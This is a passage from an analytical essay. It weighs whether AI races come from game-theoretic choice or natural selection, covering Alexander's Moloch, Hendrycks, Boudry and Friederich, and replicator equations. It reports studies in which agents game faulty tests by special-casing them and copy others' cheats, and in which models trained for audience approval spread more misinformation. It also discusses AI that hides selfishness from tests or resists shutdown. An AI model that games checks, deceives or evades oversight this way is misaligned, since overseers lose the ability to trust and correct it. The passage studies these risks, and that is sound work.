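Wilberg's alternative is the *evolutionary prisoner's dilemma*. It works like the earlier example of developers who meet in random pairs, with cooperators replacing Safe developers and defectors replacing Unsafe ones. Unless everyone is a cooperator, the cooperators' share shrinks towards zero. Wilberg also notes that when Alexander explains, near the end, why competition would not spare even a small reserve for art or love, he returns to the rats and the cancer cells but not to the prisoners or the fish farmers.

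This is a good argument against reading the essay as a colourful restatement of the prisoner's dilemma. It is less convincing as proof that the essay is about selection, because a series of choices can also get steadily worse. The dollar auction, another of Alexander's examples, works this way. Bidders compete for a dollar, but the runner-up also has to pay their bid. Someone who has bid 99 cents and is outbid at a dollar would lose 99 cents by stopping but only one cent by winning at $1.01, so they bid again. The other bidder then reasons in the same way, and the bids can climb to ten dollars without either bidder being replaced. Two developers that keep cutting their testing to a week less than the other's are doing much the same. Of the features that Wilberg finds missing from the one-shot dilemma, only the dying out requires selection.

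The rats do not quite fit Wilberg's model either. Mutual defection pays less than mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so a population of defectors should leave fewer surviving offspring than a population of cooperators. But the island supports ten thousand rats with or without art. Measured in offspring, the order is T > R = P > S, and the rats have lost only something they valued. To describe that loss, a model has to track how well the rats live separately from how fast they multiply. Wilberg's model better fits another part of the story, in which some sects notice the island's nuts are running out and eat less, greedier rats displace them, and most of the population then starves.

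The model also has only two variants, so nothing more can happen after the defectors take over. Alexander has a longer decline in mind, in which new technology keeps creating new things to give up. A model of that decline would need a steady supply of new variants.

The essay therefore describes two mechanisms, which Alexander's summary joins with the word "or". Some competitors give up the value in time, and others keep it and lose their place. In markets the two are connected, because competitors often give up the value to avoid being replaced. Wilberg does not claim that one model could fit every example. Alexander himself separates the last four, on education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress, where competition is too weak to eliminate anyone and the result is only persistent waste.

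### Whether the trap needs a cause

If Moloch is only a name for people failing to agree, it may not explain anything. Richard Ngo makes this case in *Meditations on Mot* through a dialogue about Mot, the Canaanite god of death. One character blames Mot for the lack of technology, including every uncured disease and every missing flying car. The other objects that no force is holding technology back, because lacking it is the normal state and inventing things is hard. The first character agrees, and asks why the same isn't true of coordination.

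On this view, an agreement, like a cure, can be missing because nobody has yet worked out how to make one. Ngo compares coordination to science because it takes new ideas, and cites the limited liability company as an invention that did as much for prosperity as the steam engine. He also compares it to engineering, because it takes a lot of practical work, and to security, because would-be tyrants can take over the institutions people build to cooperate. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop using it as an explanation. A commenter on the essay replied that coordination failures still deserve special attention because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build.

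Wilberg answers that selection is a single process behind many different cases, and compares its effect to that of a physical force. This is partly right. If firms merely lacked an agreement, an industry that was already careful would stay careful. Under selection, it could become careless without anyone deciding that it should, if a few careless firms grew faster than the rest, and this erosion needs an explanation.

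The comparison with a force goes too far, though. Selection moves a population towards whatever spreads fastest, which need not be defection. In a stag hunt with payoffs 2, 3, 1 and 0, the same random pairing makes Safe spread once more than half the population plays it. The downward pull in Wilberg's model comes entirely from the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so anyone who applies the model to an industry first has to show that the industry has those payoffs. Ngo's objection holds for the shocked citizens and the fish farmers, who lack only a workable agreement, but it is weaker for the rats and the cancer cells.

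### How strong competition has to be

Most of the disasters on Alexander's list do not happen, or not to the degree his essay suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through them one by one in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). People who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly often cooperate. Coffee growers do not keep putting poison in the coffee. Very few cells are cancerous, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike.

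Mowshowitz explains this in a sequel, *Perfect Competition* (2019). Perfect competition is the only kind that forces a firm to give up everything that doesn't help it compete. It requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, and full information, which together push the price down to the cost of production. Real markets hardly ever meet all these conditions, and if any of them fails, a firm may have money or freedom to spare for things its owners care about.

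Mowshowitz also doubts that the decline could go on indefinitely. A group that gives up everything for short-term advantage stops maintaining its infrastructure and raising its children properly, and eventually a new threat destroys it. *Moloch and multi-level selection* (2020) draws a related point from his essays, that in a changing world no strategy stays the best for long. This limits ruthlessness where groups can collapse one at a time and others can take their place, but it would help little if the collapse destroyed everyone.

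Other critics have stressed that people have foresight and evolution does not. People could see an approaching asteroid and act. The fish farmers could sign a contract that takes effect only if all thousand of them sign. Each would then be choosing between $0 and $700 a month, and a court could fine anyone who later switched off a filter. Rats and cells could not make such a contract. One stubborn farmer could still demand payment for signing, however, and the plan relies on a court, which rival states do not have. Firms can also merge, as PayPal and its rival X.com agreed to do on 50-50 terms in 2000, when their leaders had come to fear a financial crash more than they feared each other. These objections are strongest where the essay treats companies as if they were organisms, and they do not apply to its example of cancer.

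Alexander had anticipated much of this in 2014. His essay names four things that hold competition back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to undermine the first three. He compares spare resources to a dead whale that sinks to the ocean floor. The animals that find it have plenty to eat until they have multiplied and finished it, and then scarcity returns. He thinks humanity is living on a similar surplus now, and that beings able to copy themselves quickly, as software can, would soon use it up. Wilberg uses the same argument against critics who point to how much people cooperate today.

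The two sides disagree less about the long run than they seem to. Mowshowitz concedes that everyday resistance to Moloch would not be enough against artificial general intelligence. But the whale metaphor allows any amount of cooperation to be attributed to spare resources. The claim becomes testable if those resources are measured separately. If they protect caution, developers can be expected to cut their safety work when money gets tight, and rich developers to do more of it than otherwise similar poor ones. Alexander later took a milder view of spare capacity, which he calls slack. *Studies On Slack* (2020) describes slack and total competition as complements, neither of them stronger, and slack as a way to win competitions by not trying too hard. If that is right, selection could sometimes preserve slack.

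### What the metaphor hides about AI developers

A developer's leaders may say that they have to move fast because a less careful company would otherwise take their place. They are justifying a choice with a prediction about selection, and the prediction may be wrong. *Perfect Competition* argues that the damage often comes from expecting perfect competition rather than from the competition itself. A developer that could have survived three more months of testing may skip them because its leaders are sure that careful companies fail. Its rivals see the early release and draw the same conclusion. Someone who blames Moloch would see no difference between this and an industry whose careful companies really did fail. But better information about customers and rivals could help only the developers that had misjudged the danger.

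Frontier AI has few developers and is extremely expensive to enter, so it is not perfectly competitive. It looks more like what Mowshowitz calls "super-perfect" competition, in which companies spend heavily to enter a market they hope to dominate later, too many of them make the same bet, and none can easily leave. His examples are ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines. Developers that have already paid for their data centres could face this kind of pressure even though there are few of them. The match is incomplete, because super-perfect competition also requires products that customers treat as interchangeable.

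Alexander's own coffee example also suggests that competition erodes some kinds of caution more than others, a difference that talk of Moloch ignores. Growers cannot let the taste get much worse, because customers would notice, but they might use a toxic pesticide that customers don't know about. Similarly, an AI developer has commercial reasons to stop its product from deleting a customer's files, but much weaker ones to spend months checking for a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought anything. If competition wears caution down, the kinds that customers can't see should go first, and a developer's products could seem safer every year even as those kinds disappeared.

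As Ngo grants, blaming Moloch has a clear advantage, because people who blame an abstract force blame each other less. With AI, however, that force acts through a small number of executives and officials whose decisions are often on record. Unlike a rat on the island, which could not have saved art by behaving differently, the head of a leading developer may be able to change what several rivals do, especially if the race is a stag hunt.

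The essay's ending matters most for AI, because there Alexander concludes that only a "Gardener" with power over the whole universe could stop competition from destroying human values. He hopes that one superintelligence will share those values and get far enough ahead to suppress every rival permanently. A developer that believes this, and trusts its own values more than its competitors', has a new reason to race. In the earlier games, this belief raises T, the payoff for being Unsafe against a Safe rival, because winning alone now includes the chance to end the competition forever.

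## The claim that natural selection drives AI races

Alexander's essay does not separate choice from selection. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made an argument based on selection that concerns AI systems more than the companies that build them. He argued that evolutionary forces will influence which systems people copy and which they drop, and that the most influential systems will therefore probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building unselfish ones.

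### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems undergo natural selection because they meet Lewontin's three conditions for it. The systems vary, because companies adapt them to different jobs and put different limits on them. They inherit traits, because engineers build each one from the code, data and methods of earlier ones. They differ in success, because people adopt some and abandon others. Hendrycks adds that software generations can be very short, so changes that would take a species thousands of years could happen to AI systems within a year.

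Competition among firms and militaries is the selection pressure. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options. It may seldom use them, but when breaking the law is profitable, it does better than its law-abiding rival, and other companies notice. Hendrycks expects selection to favour other traits in the same way, such as seeming more useful than one is, gaining resources, and being hard to switch off. For example, an assistant built into all of a firm's daily operations is more likely to be running a few years later than one the firm can remove in an afternoon.

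Evolution has also produced cooperation, as when vampire bats share blood with others that have failed to feed. Hendrycks thinks the usual causes of cooperation would help AI systems cooperate with each other but not with people. Returning favours makes sense only while both sides have something to offer. A tendency to favour relatives would lead AI systems to favour other AI systems. Groups that cooperate may outdo groups that don't, but a group made up only of AI systems might outdo one that also includes people.

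Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, as a cuckoo can. The definition is so broad that it can include an obedient program that replaces a typist. Selfishness in this sense is easy to predict and not always alarming. The narrower conclusion that successful systems will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints" is alarming, but it needs more support than evolution's general tendency to produce selfish creatures.

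Hendrycks's historical evidence is about control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that displaced such programs are more capable but much harder to understand, and developers accepted that loss because they wanted the performance. Competition did weaken a safety property here, but the example doesn't show systems becoming selfish. Many researchers also learned the new methods, so the methods changed faster than the researchers were replaced.

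Hendrycks argues that rivalry between companies and states creates the pressure that shapes AI systems. He mostly uses natural selection to explain what a race would do to those systems, although people often cite him for the idea that natural selection drives the race. To explain the race itself, he relies on game theory. For example, he describes an AI arms race between states as a collective action problem, in which leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons over certain defeat.

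### Rönn's Darwinian trap

Kristian Rönn applies natural selection to the competitors themselves. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, a summary of the book *The Darwinian Trap*, Rönn treats natural selection as a process that can act on chemicals, companies, countries or ideas, as long as they vary, succeed at different rates and retain what worked. Rönn calls a selection pressure a "Darwinian demon" if it drives short-sighted behaviour with widespread bad consequences over time. Examples include cancer, corporate fraud, grade inflation and tax havens.

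Social media shows how the process works in an industry. One platform introduces endless scrolling or promotes posts that make people angry. Its users stay longer, so other platforms have to adopt similar features to remain relevant, and the features eventually become standard.

Rönn sees the same pattern in the history of weapons and the use of natural resources. Societies that exploited resources ruthlessly grew more powerful than those that did not. Rivalry for power drove the development of weapons from stone axes to nuclear bombs, and the United States and China are now repeating the pattern with superintelligence. Rönn argues that at some point a state can no longer opt out.

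Selection among societies is plausible over thousands of years, since many have conquered or absorbed others. It is much less plausible as an account of two states over a decade. Neither the United States nor China is likely to die out and be replaced by a less careful state, and selection has very little to act on in a population of two. Rönn's own example from the Second World War is about expectations. The scientists at Los Alamos believed they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb, and that belief made stopping unthinkable to them without any careful state having to disappear first.

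Rönn lists multipolar traps, Moloch, races to the bottom and the tragedy of the commons as other names for Darwinian demons. Rönn therefore explains overfishing on the Grand Banks first with a payoff table and an inefficient Nash equilibrium, and then with natural selection, which favours those who break their quotas until only they remain. Treating the terms as synonyms obscures the difference between competitors who would welcome a binding rule and survivors who might oppose it, which Alexander's workshop owners illustrated.

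### Developers, models or ways of working

In AI, the population under selection could be any of at least three things.

| Population | What varies | What passes on | What counts as dying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Time spent on testing, money spent on safety, readiness to release | Habits, staff and capital, from one year to the next or to a spin-off | Bankruptcy, a sale, or falling too far behind to build frontier models |
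| Models | Honesty, obedience, ability, cost | Code, data and training methods reused in later models | The developer retires the model and builds nothing more from it |
| Ways of working | Testing schedules, training methods, rules for release | Whatever other developers copy | Everyone stops using the method, though every company may survive |

Developers fit the Darwinian pattern less well than models or ways of working do. Few companies work at the frontier, they rarely fail, and a new chief executive can change a company's habits in a week, which weakens heredity. Models turn over much faster and clearly inherit much from earlier models, but each exists because people decided to build it. Ways of working change fastest, since a method can spread through an industry without any company closing.

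Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows why the populations need to be separated. Internet Explorer once dominated the market but lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft gave it up in 2022. Microsoft itself survived and changed course. It now offers a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so that technology has spread from one company to another.

An equation by the population geneticist George Price, which Hendrycks cites, can keep these processes apart. Let *z* be some trait of each member of a population, such as its weeks of testing, and let *w* be the number of copies that the member leaves, or how much it grows. The average of *z* then changes by

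Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

where a bar means an average, Cov is the covariance and E is the expected value. The covariance part is selection. It is negative if members that test for less time grow faster. The other part covers any difference between a member and its own successors, including whatever the member has learned, copied or decided.

Suppose half of an industry tests for ten weeks and half for two, so the average is six. If the two-week firms double in size and the others stay the same, the average, weighted by size, falls to about 4.7 weeks. Selection causes the whole drop, because no firm has changed its schedule. The average would also fall to about 4.7 weeks if no firm grew and each cut its testing by one and a third weeks, but selection would play no part. Showing that selection is making an industry careless therefore requires figures for individual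 firms.

Whether natural selection drives AI races also depends on whether the population is taken to be developers or their methods. When a careful firm copies a careless rival's short schedule, no developer has been replaced, but the short schedule has become more common. Selection could therefore explain how careless methods spread while explaining almost nothing about which developers survive.

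### Breeding instead of wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but doubt that much follows from this. They use an idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". A population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully its members are copied, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how much success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Growing empires are a marginal case because they expand at different rates without clearly reproducing, and AI developers look much like them in this respect.

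Variation can arise differently in AI systems than in living things, where it comes largely from random mutation and the recombination of genes. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not say where variation among AI systems would come from. It could come from copying errors, as with DNA, or from deliberate changes by engineers. Engineers can make large changes, whereas evolution normally has to move in small steps, each of which must produce organisms that survive. An engineer who understands aerodynamics can design a new wing without going through thousands of slight alterations, and an AI developer can likewise discard an old design and start again.

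AI companies also differ from most animals in how they inherit traits. Most animals inherit only from their parents, whereas companies copy from competitors, and open models make this easier. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as such horizontal copying blurs the lines of descent. This is convincing for developers, since a careful company can copy a rival's best idea without copying the rival's carelessness, and so avoid being replaced. It is less convincing for ways of working. Bacteria also pass genes sideways, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they still evolve. Free copying may weaken selection among companies while speeding up the spread of whatever methods they find profitable.

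Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who does the selecting. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, who choose which animals reproduce. Breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions as fully as selection in the wild does, but the results can be very different. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using two definitions of natural selection. They say he uses a minimal definition, which includes breeding, to establish that selection will act on AI, but his prediction that AI will be selfish relies on blind selection, with no breeder in charge.

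By their test, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. AI systems fully qualify so far, because people decide which new models to build, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and models don't reproduce by competing in the wild. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, depending on what its breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

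The question then is what developers want, and if they are racing, they may want speed and ability more than obedience. Boudry and Friederich respond by citing two technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

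Pan Am's fate is an example of selection among companies favouring caution. But airlines have a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes, because crashes kill their customers. Nuclear power owes much of its record to strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich say that competition need not erode safety, provided that consumers, regulators and courts reward safety. They also admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes its failures harder to foresee, and that its makers understand it less well. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, though crops sometimes turned poisonous in the process.

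Breeders can remove only the traits they can detect, and Hendrycks argues that a capable system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument is close to circular as an explanation of how selfishness evolves. They add that a Darwinian version of the argument would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding.

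Hiding cannot create selfishness, but testing can still change which kind of selfish system survives. In a group of 100 candidate systems, 80 might be harmless, ten openly selfish and ten secretly selfish. If tests remove nine of the openly selfish systems and one of the secretly selfish ones, 90 systems remain and ten of them are selfish. The selfish share has fallen from 20% to 11%, as the designers wanted, but nine of the ten remaining selfish systems hide it. For selfishness to become more common overall, the systems that hide it would also have to perform better than the harmless ones, and that is the part of Hendrycks's argument that needs evidence.

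Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one danger. Just as domestic animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates again, AI systems could come under blind selection if they began to copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for computing power and money. The survivors might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. A reckless person might set up such a contest deliberately, or it might start by accident. Even then, they suggest, very intelligent systems might plan their own improvement instead of evolving blindly. But if there were many such systems, the ones that spread fastest could still displace the others, even if each planned its future carefully, much as companies run by intelligent people can displace one another.

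In a 2026 Quillette essay, Boudry calls it strange that people worried about AI have neglected the Darwinian route to selfishness. He argues that selection has demonstrably produced selfish creatures, whereas the more popular theory, that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power as a means to its goals, rests on contested assumptions. Three biologists and AI scholars criticised the domestication argument in a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that warned of "evolvable AI". Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that the journal has since published a commentary in response and a short reply from the three.

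### The missing model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks offered a string of verbal arguments instead of the kind of model used in evolutionary biology and economics. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked what justified so extreme a conclusion without a model.

Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least at first, keep and recommend the AI systems that please them. People preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, for example, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which someone who delegates work ties the reward to the result. Such contracts might get the best possible work out of AI systems that don't mind risk. If AI systems shirk altogether, people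 will stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

The assumption about pleasing people is easy to put in a simple model. Suppose an assistant that cuts corners earns its user *b* more per job than an honest one. With probability *d* somebody discovers what it did, which costs the user L. Users who care only about their own returns will keep and recommend the corner-cutting assistant if

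*b* > *d*L

If *b* is 2 and L is 10, the corner-cutter spreads when the chance of discovery is below 20%, and the honest assistant spreads when it is above 20%. The formula excludes harm to anyone other than the user. If a court made users pay for that harm and L rose to 100, the threshold would fall to 2%.

Selection by users can favour good behaviour, as Cowen argues, or bad behaviour, as Hendrycks argues, depending on how often people notice misconduct and whom it harms. Buyers can prefer a product that treats other people worse. Rönn cites a 2016 study in which most participants agreed that self-driving cars should protect everyone's welfare, even at the expense of their passengers, but were three times less likely to buy such a car for themselves.

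Contracts are similarly limited because they can reward only results that somebody can check. Two experiments have since examined what AI systems do when the people or programs judging them have incomplete information.

### Training for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages, and another language model, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. They then trained the model on the message the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

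El and Zou compared each trained model with its original on a different set of items. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but El and Zou still had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Problem | Share of messages before | Share after |
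| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

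In one case, a pitch for a watch cover claimed that it was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. In another, a post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also contained more populist language, and the posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches in a thousand, and it brought Qwen almost no advantage. Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. The paper's headline figures look more consistent because they pair results from different runs. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen without it.

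El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, relative to the original models. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the popularity gains were real, at least for sales. The link between popularity and dishonesty is therefore reasonably strong for marketing and populism and weak for the rest.

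The experiment includes selection, but only among messages. The messages varied, the audience preferred some of them, and the preferred ones shaped later messages. Training changed each model, but no model replaced another. No company failed or copied another either, so the experiment cannot show that honest developers lose out in a real market.

El and Zou's experiment does reveal a gap in the domestication argument. They controlled every step of the models' reproduction, as breeders do, and did not want dishonest models. They got somewhat dishonest ones anyway because they left the choice to an audience that could not check the models' claims. Darwin described something similar as "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed just by favouring the animals they like. Like breeders, AI developers can also refuse a job. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models for the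 election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI systems can also change one another's behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed. An agent could honestly submit code that failed, or stop and report the fault. It could also break its instructions and cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

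When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents using the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, into teams that shared a record of each member's code. Code that had passed the tests was marked "accepted". Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Copying does not account for all of that increase. The teams' instructions also included a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents working alone had no cheat to copy and were responding to what they had learned about the reward, as a player in a game responds to the payoffs. Seeing a cheat added to the effect. In a later experiment with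 the same model, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

The clearest evidence of copying comes from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which no work carried a label. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. The cheating rate after three rounds was 12% where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

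Some agents copied even rejected cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the finding that they copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones. Any cheat, accepted or not, also shows an agent a way to pass a test that honest code cannot pass.

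This is imitation rather than selection among agents, because the models' internal settings stayed fixed and no cheating agent replaced an honest one. If we count methods, rather than agents, as the population, the cheat did gain copies at the expense of honest methods, but it was only weakly inherited. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. The habit would last only if something stored it, such as a shared memory or the training data for a later model, and Vaid leaves open whether that would happen.

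The study also found variation that selection could act on. When shown one accepted cheat, 86% of agents using OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 cheated, as did 58% of those using gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company that chose its AI system by how many visible tests its code passed would rank Claude last on these problems and buy a model that cheats. If the company also ran hidden tests, the models that cheat would lose their advantage. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before any work is accepted, to stop agents copying one another, but this would also change which models customers keep.

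## When choice and selection lead to the same outcome

A careless habit can spread because careless developers grow faster or because other developers copy them. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, cover both cases with one equation, later called the replicator equation. They start from the idea that successful strategies become more common, either because individuals switch to whatever is doing well or because successful individuals leave more offspring who behave the same way. The equation needs only a game-theory payoff table, so it can be used to find exactly when selection and choice lead to the same result.

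### Deriving the equation

In a very large population, developers meet in random pairs and play the 5-3-1-0 game. A share *x* of them is Safe, and the remaining 1 − *x* is Unsafe. A Safe developer earns 3 against another Safe one and 0 against an Unsafe one, so it averages 3*x*. An Unsafe developer earns 5 against a Safe one and 1 against another Unsafe one, so it averages 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*.

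Now treat these earnings as growth rates. If one group of companies grows more slowly than its industry, its share shrinks at a rate equal to the difference. The average growth rate here is

*x*(3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(1 + 4*x*) = 1 + 3*x* − *x*²

Subtracting this from 3*x*, the growth rate of the Safe developers, leaves *x*² − 1, which is the same as −(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*). Multiplying by their present share gives the speed at which that share changes:

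d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)

In any mixed population, *x*, 1 − *x* and 1 + *x* are all positive, so the minus sign makes Safe's share fall. Safe dies out from any mixed starting population, even one in which 99% of developers are Safe.

The decline is slow at first, so an industry would still look careful early on. If one unit of time is how long a group with a payoff of 1 takes to grow about 2.7-fold, Safe takes 1.2 units to fall the 9 points from 99% to 90%, and 3.0 more to fall the 80 points from 90% to 10%.

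Swapping the two highest payoffs turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual Safe now pays 5, and being Unsafe against a Safe rival pays 3. Safe developers earn 5*x* on average and Unsafe ones earn 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*. The same steps give

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 1)

The direction of change now depends on 3*x* − 1, which is positive only when *x* is above one third.

| Share that is Safe | Rate of change, prisoner's dilemma | Rate of change, stag hunt |
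| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 30% | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| One third | −0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.38 | +0.13 |
| 90% | −0.17 | +0.15 |

These are the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, where a developer should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is above one third. The threshold for the share of Safe developers is also one third because, in a large population whose members meet at random, that share equals the probability of meeting a Safe developer.

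For any payoffs T, R, P and S, the equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[(R − T)*x* + (S − P)(1 − *x*)]

The outcome of selection depends on how R compares with T and S with P, the same comparisons a player makes when working out the best reply to each strategy. In a stag hunt, the threshold is (P − S) / (P − S + R − T). If customers rewarded a lone Safe developer enough to raise S from 0 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from one third to one fifth. In the earlier example of chicken (T = 5, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0), the population moves towards a mix that is one third Safe and returns to it after a disturbance.

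Shared harm has no effect on the equation because, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, the equation stays the same if everyone's payoff against a particular strategy changes by the same amount. Suppose each Unsafe developer did 10 units of damage to whichever developer it met. In the dilemma, P would fall from 1 to −9 and S from 0 to −10. An Unsafe industry would then shrink instead of growing, but Safe would lose its share exactly as fast as before. A self-interested player's best reply would also stay the same.

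### Where players and populations agree

Hofbauer and Sigmund collect three general results that connect the replicator equation to game theory:

- Strictly dominated strategies disappear.
- Stable resting points are Nash equilibria.
- Strict Nash equilibria are stable.

A strictly dominated strategy, such as Safe in the dilemma, does worse than some alternative against every possible mix of opponents. In a population that starts with every strategy present, the dominated strategy's share falls towards zero even if nobody is rational.

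A resting point is a mix of strategies at which the shares stop changing. It is stable if the population stays close to it after a small disturbance. If another strategy did better at a resting point, the share of developers using it would grow from a few, and the population would move away from that point. So a resting point can be stable only if no alternative does better there, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

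An equilibrium is strict if anyone who switches alone does worse. All-Unsafe is strict in both games, while all-Safe is strict only in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, nearly two thirds of a Safe industry could turn Unsafe and the industry would still return to all-Safe.

Before biologists had the equation, they had a version of equilibrium called an evolutionarily stable strategy. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) defined it in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* as, roughly, a strategy that no rare mutant can beat once most of the population uses it. They wanted to explain why many male snakes wrestle without using their fangs. In their computer simulation, "Hawks", which always fight to injure, lost an average of 19.5 points against each other. "Mice", which flee as soon as they sense danger, gained 19.5 against Hawks, so a population of Hawks wasn't stable. A population of "Retaliators", which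 fight dangerously only when attacked, was stable.

Selection can therefore favour restraint, but this result depended on the stakes. Hawk became stable when the chance of serious injury from each dangerous move rose from 10% to 90%. It also became the best strategy when retreating unhurt was as bad as being injured, as for an animal that fights only once in its life. If developers expect to race only once, with nothing for the loser, their race looks more like that animal's fight than the snakes' wrestling.

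Copying can have exactly the same effect as reproduction. Suppose each developer occasionally looks at a randomly chosen rival and, if the rival earns more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that this rule produces the replicator equation, even though no developer ever closes. Developers who instead calculate their best reply to the current state of the industry reach the same outcomes in both games, with the same one-third threshold.

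Developers who calculate their payoffs can, however, adopt a strategy that nobody is using, whereas copying and reproduction only spread existing strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma, an industry in which everyone plays Safe is a resting point of the replicator equation, though not a Nash equilibrium. Under selection, it lasts until a careless variant appears, and *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* notes that a single defector is enough to start the decline. If the developers understand their payoffs, it ends as soon as one of them acts on that knowledge.

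Choice and selection also match less closely in games with three or more strategies. In some games like rock-paper-scissors, the population cycles without settling at the equilibrium. Under some copying rules, a strategy can survive even though a mixture of the others would always beat it. Neither can happen when the only strategies are Safe and Unsafe.

### Crossing the threshold together

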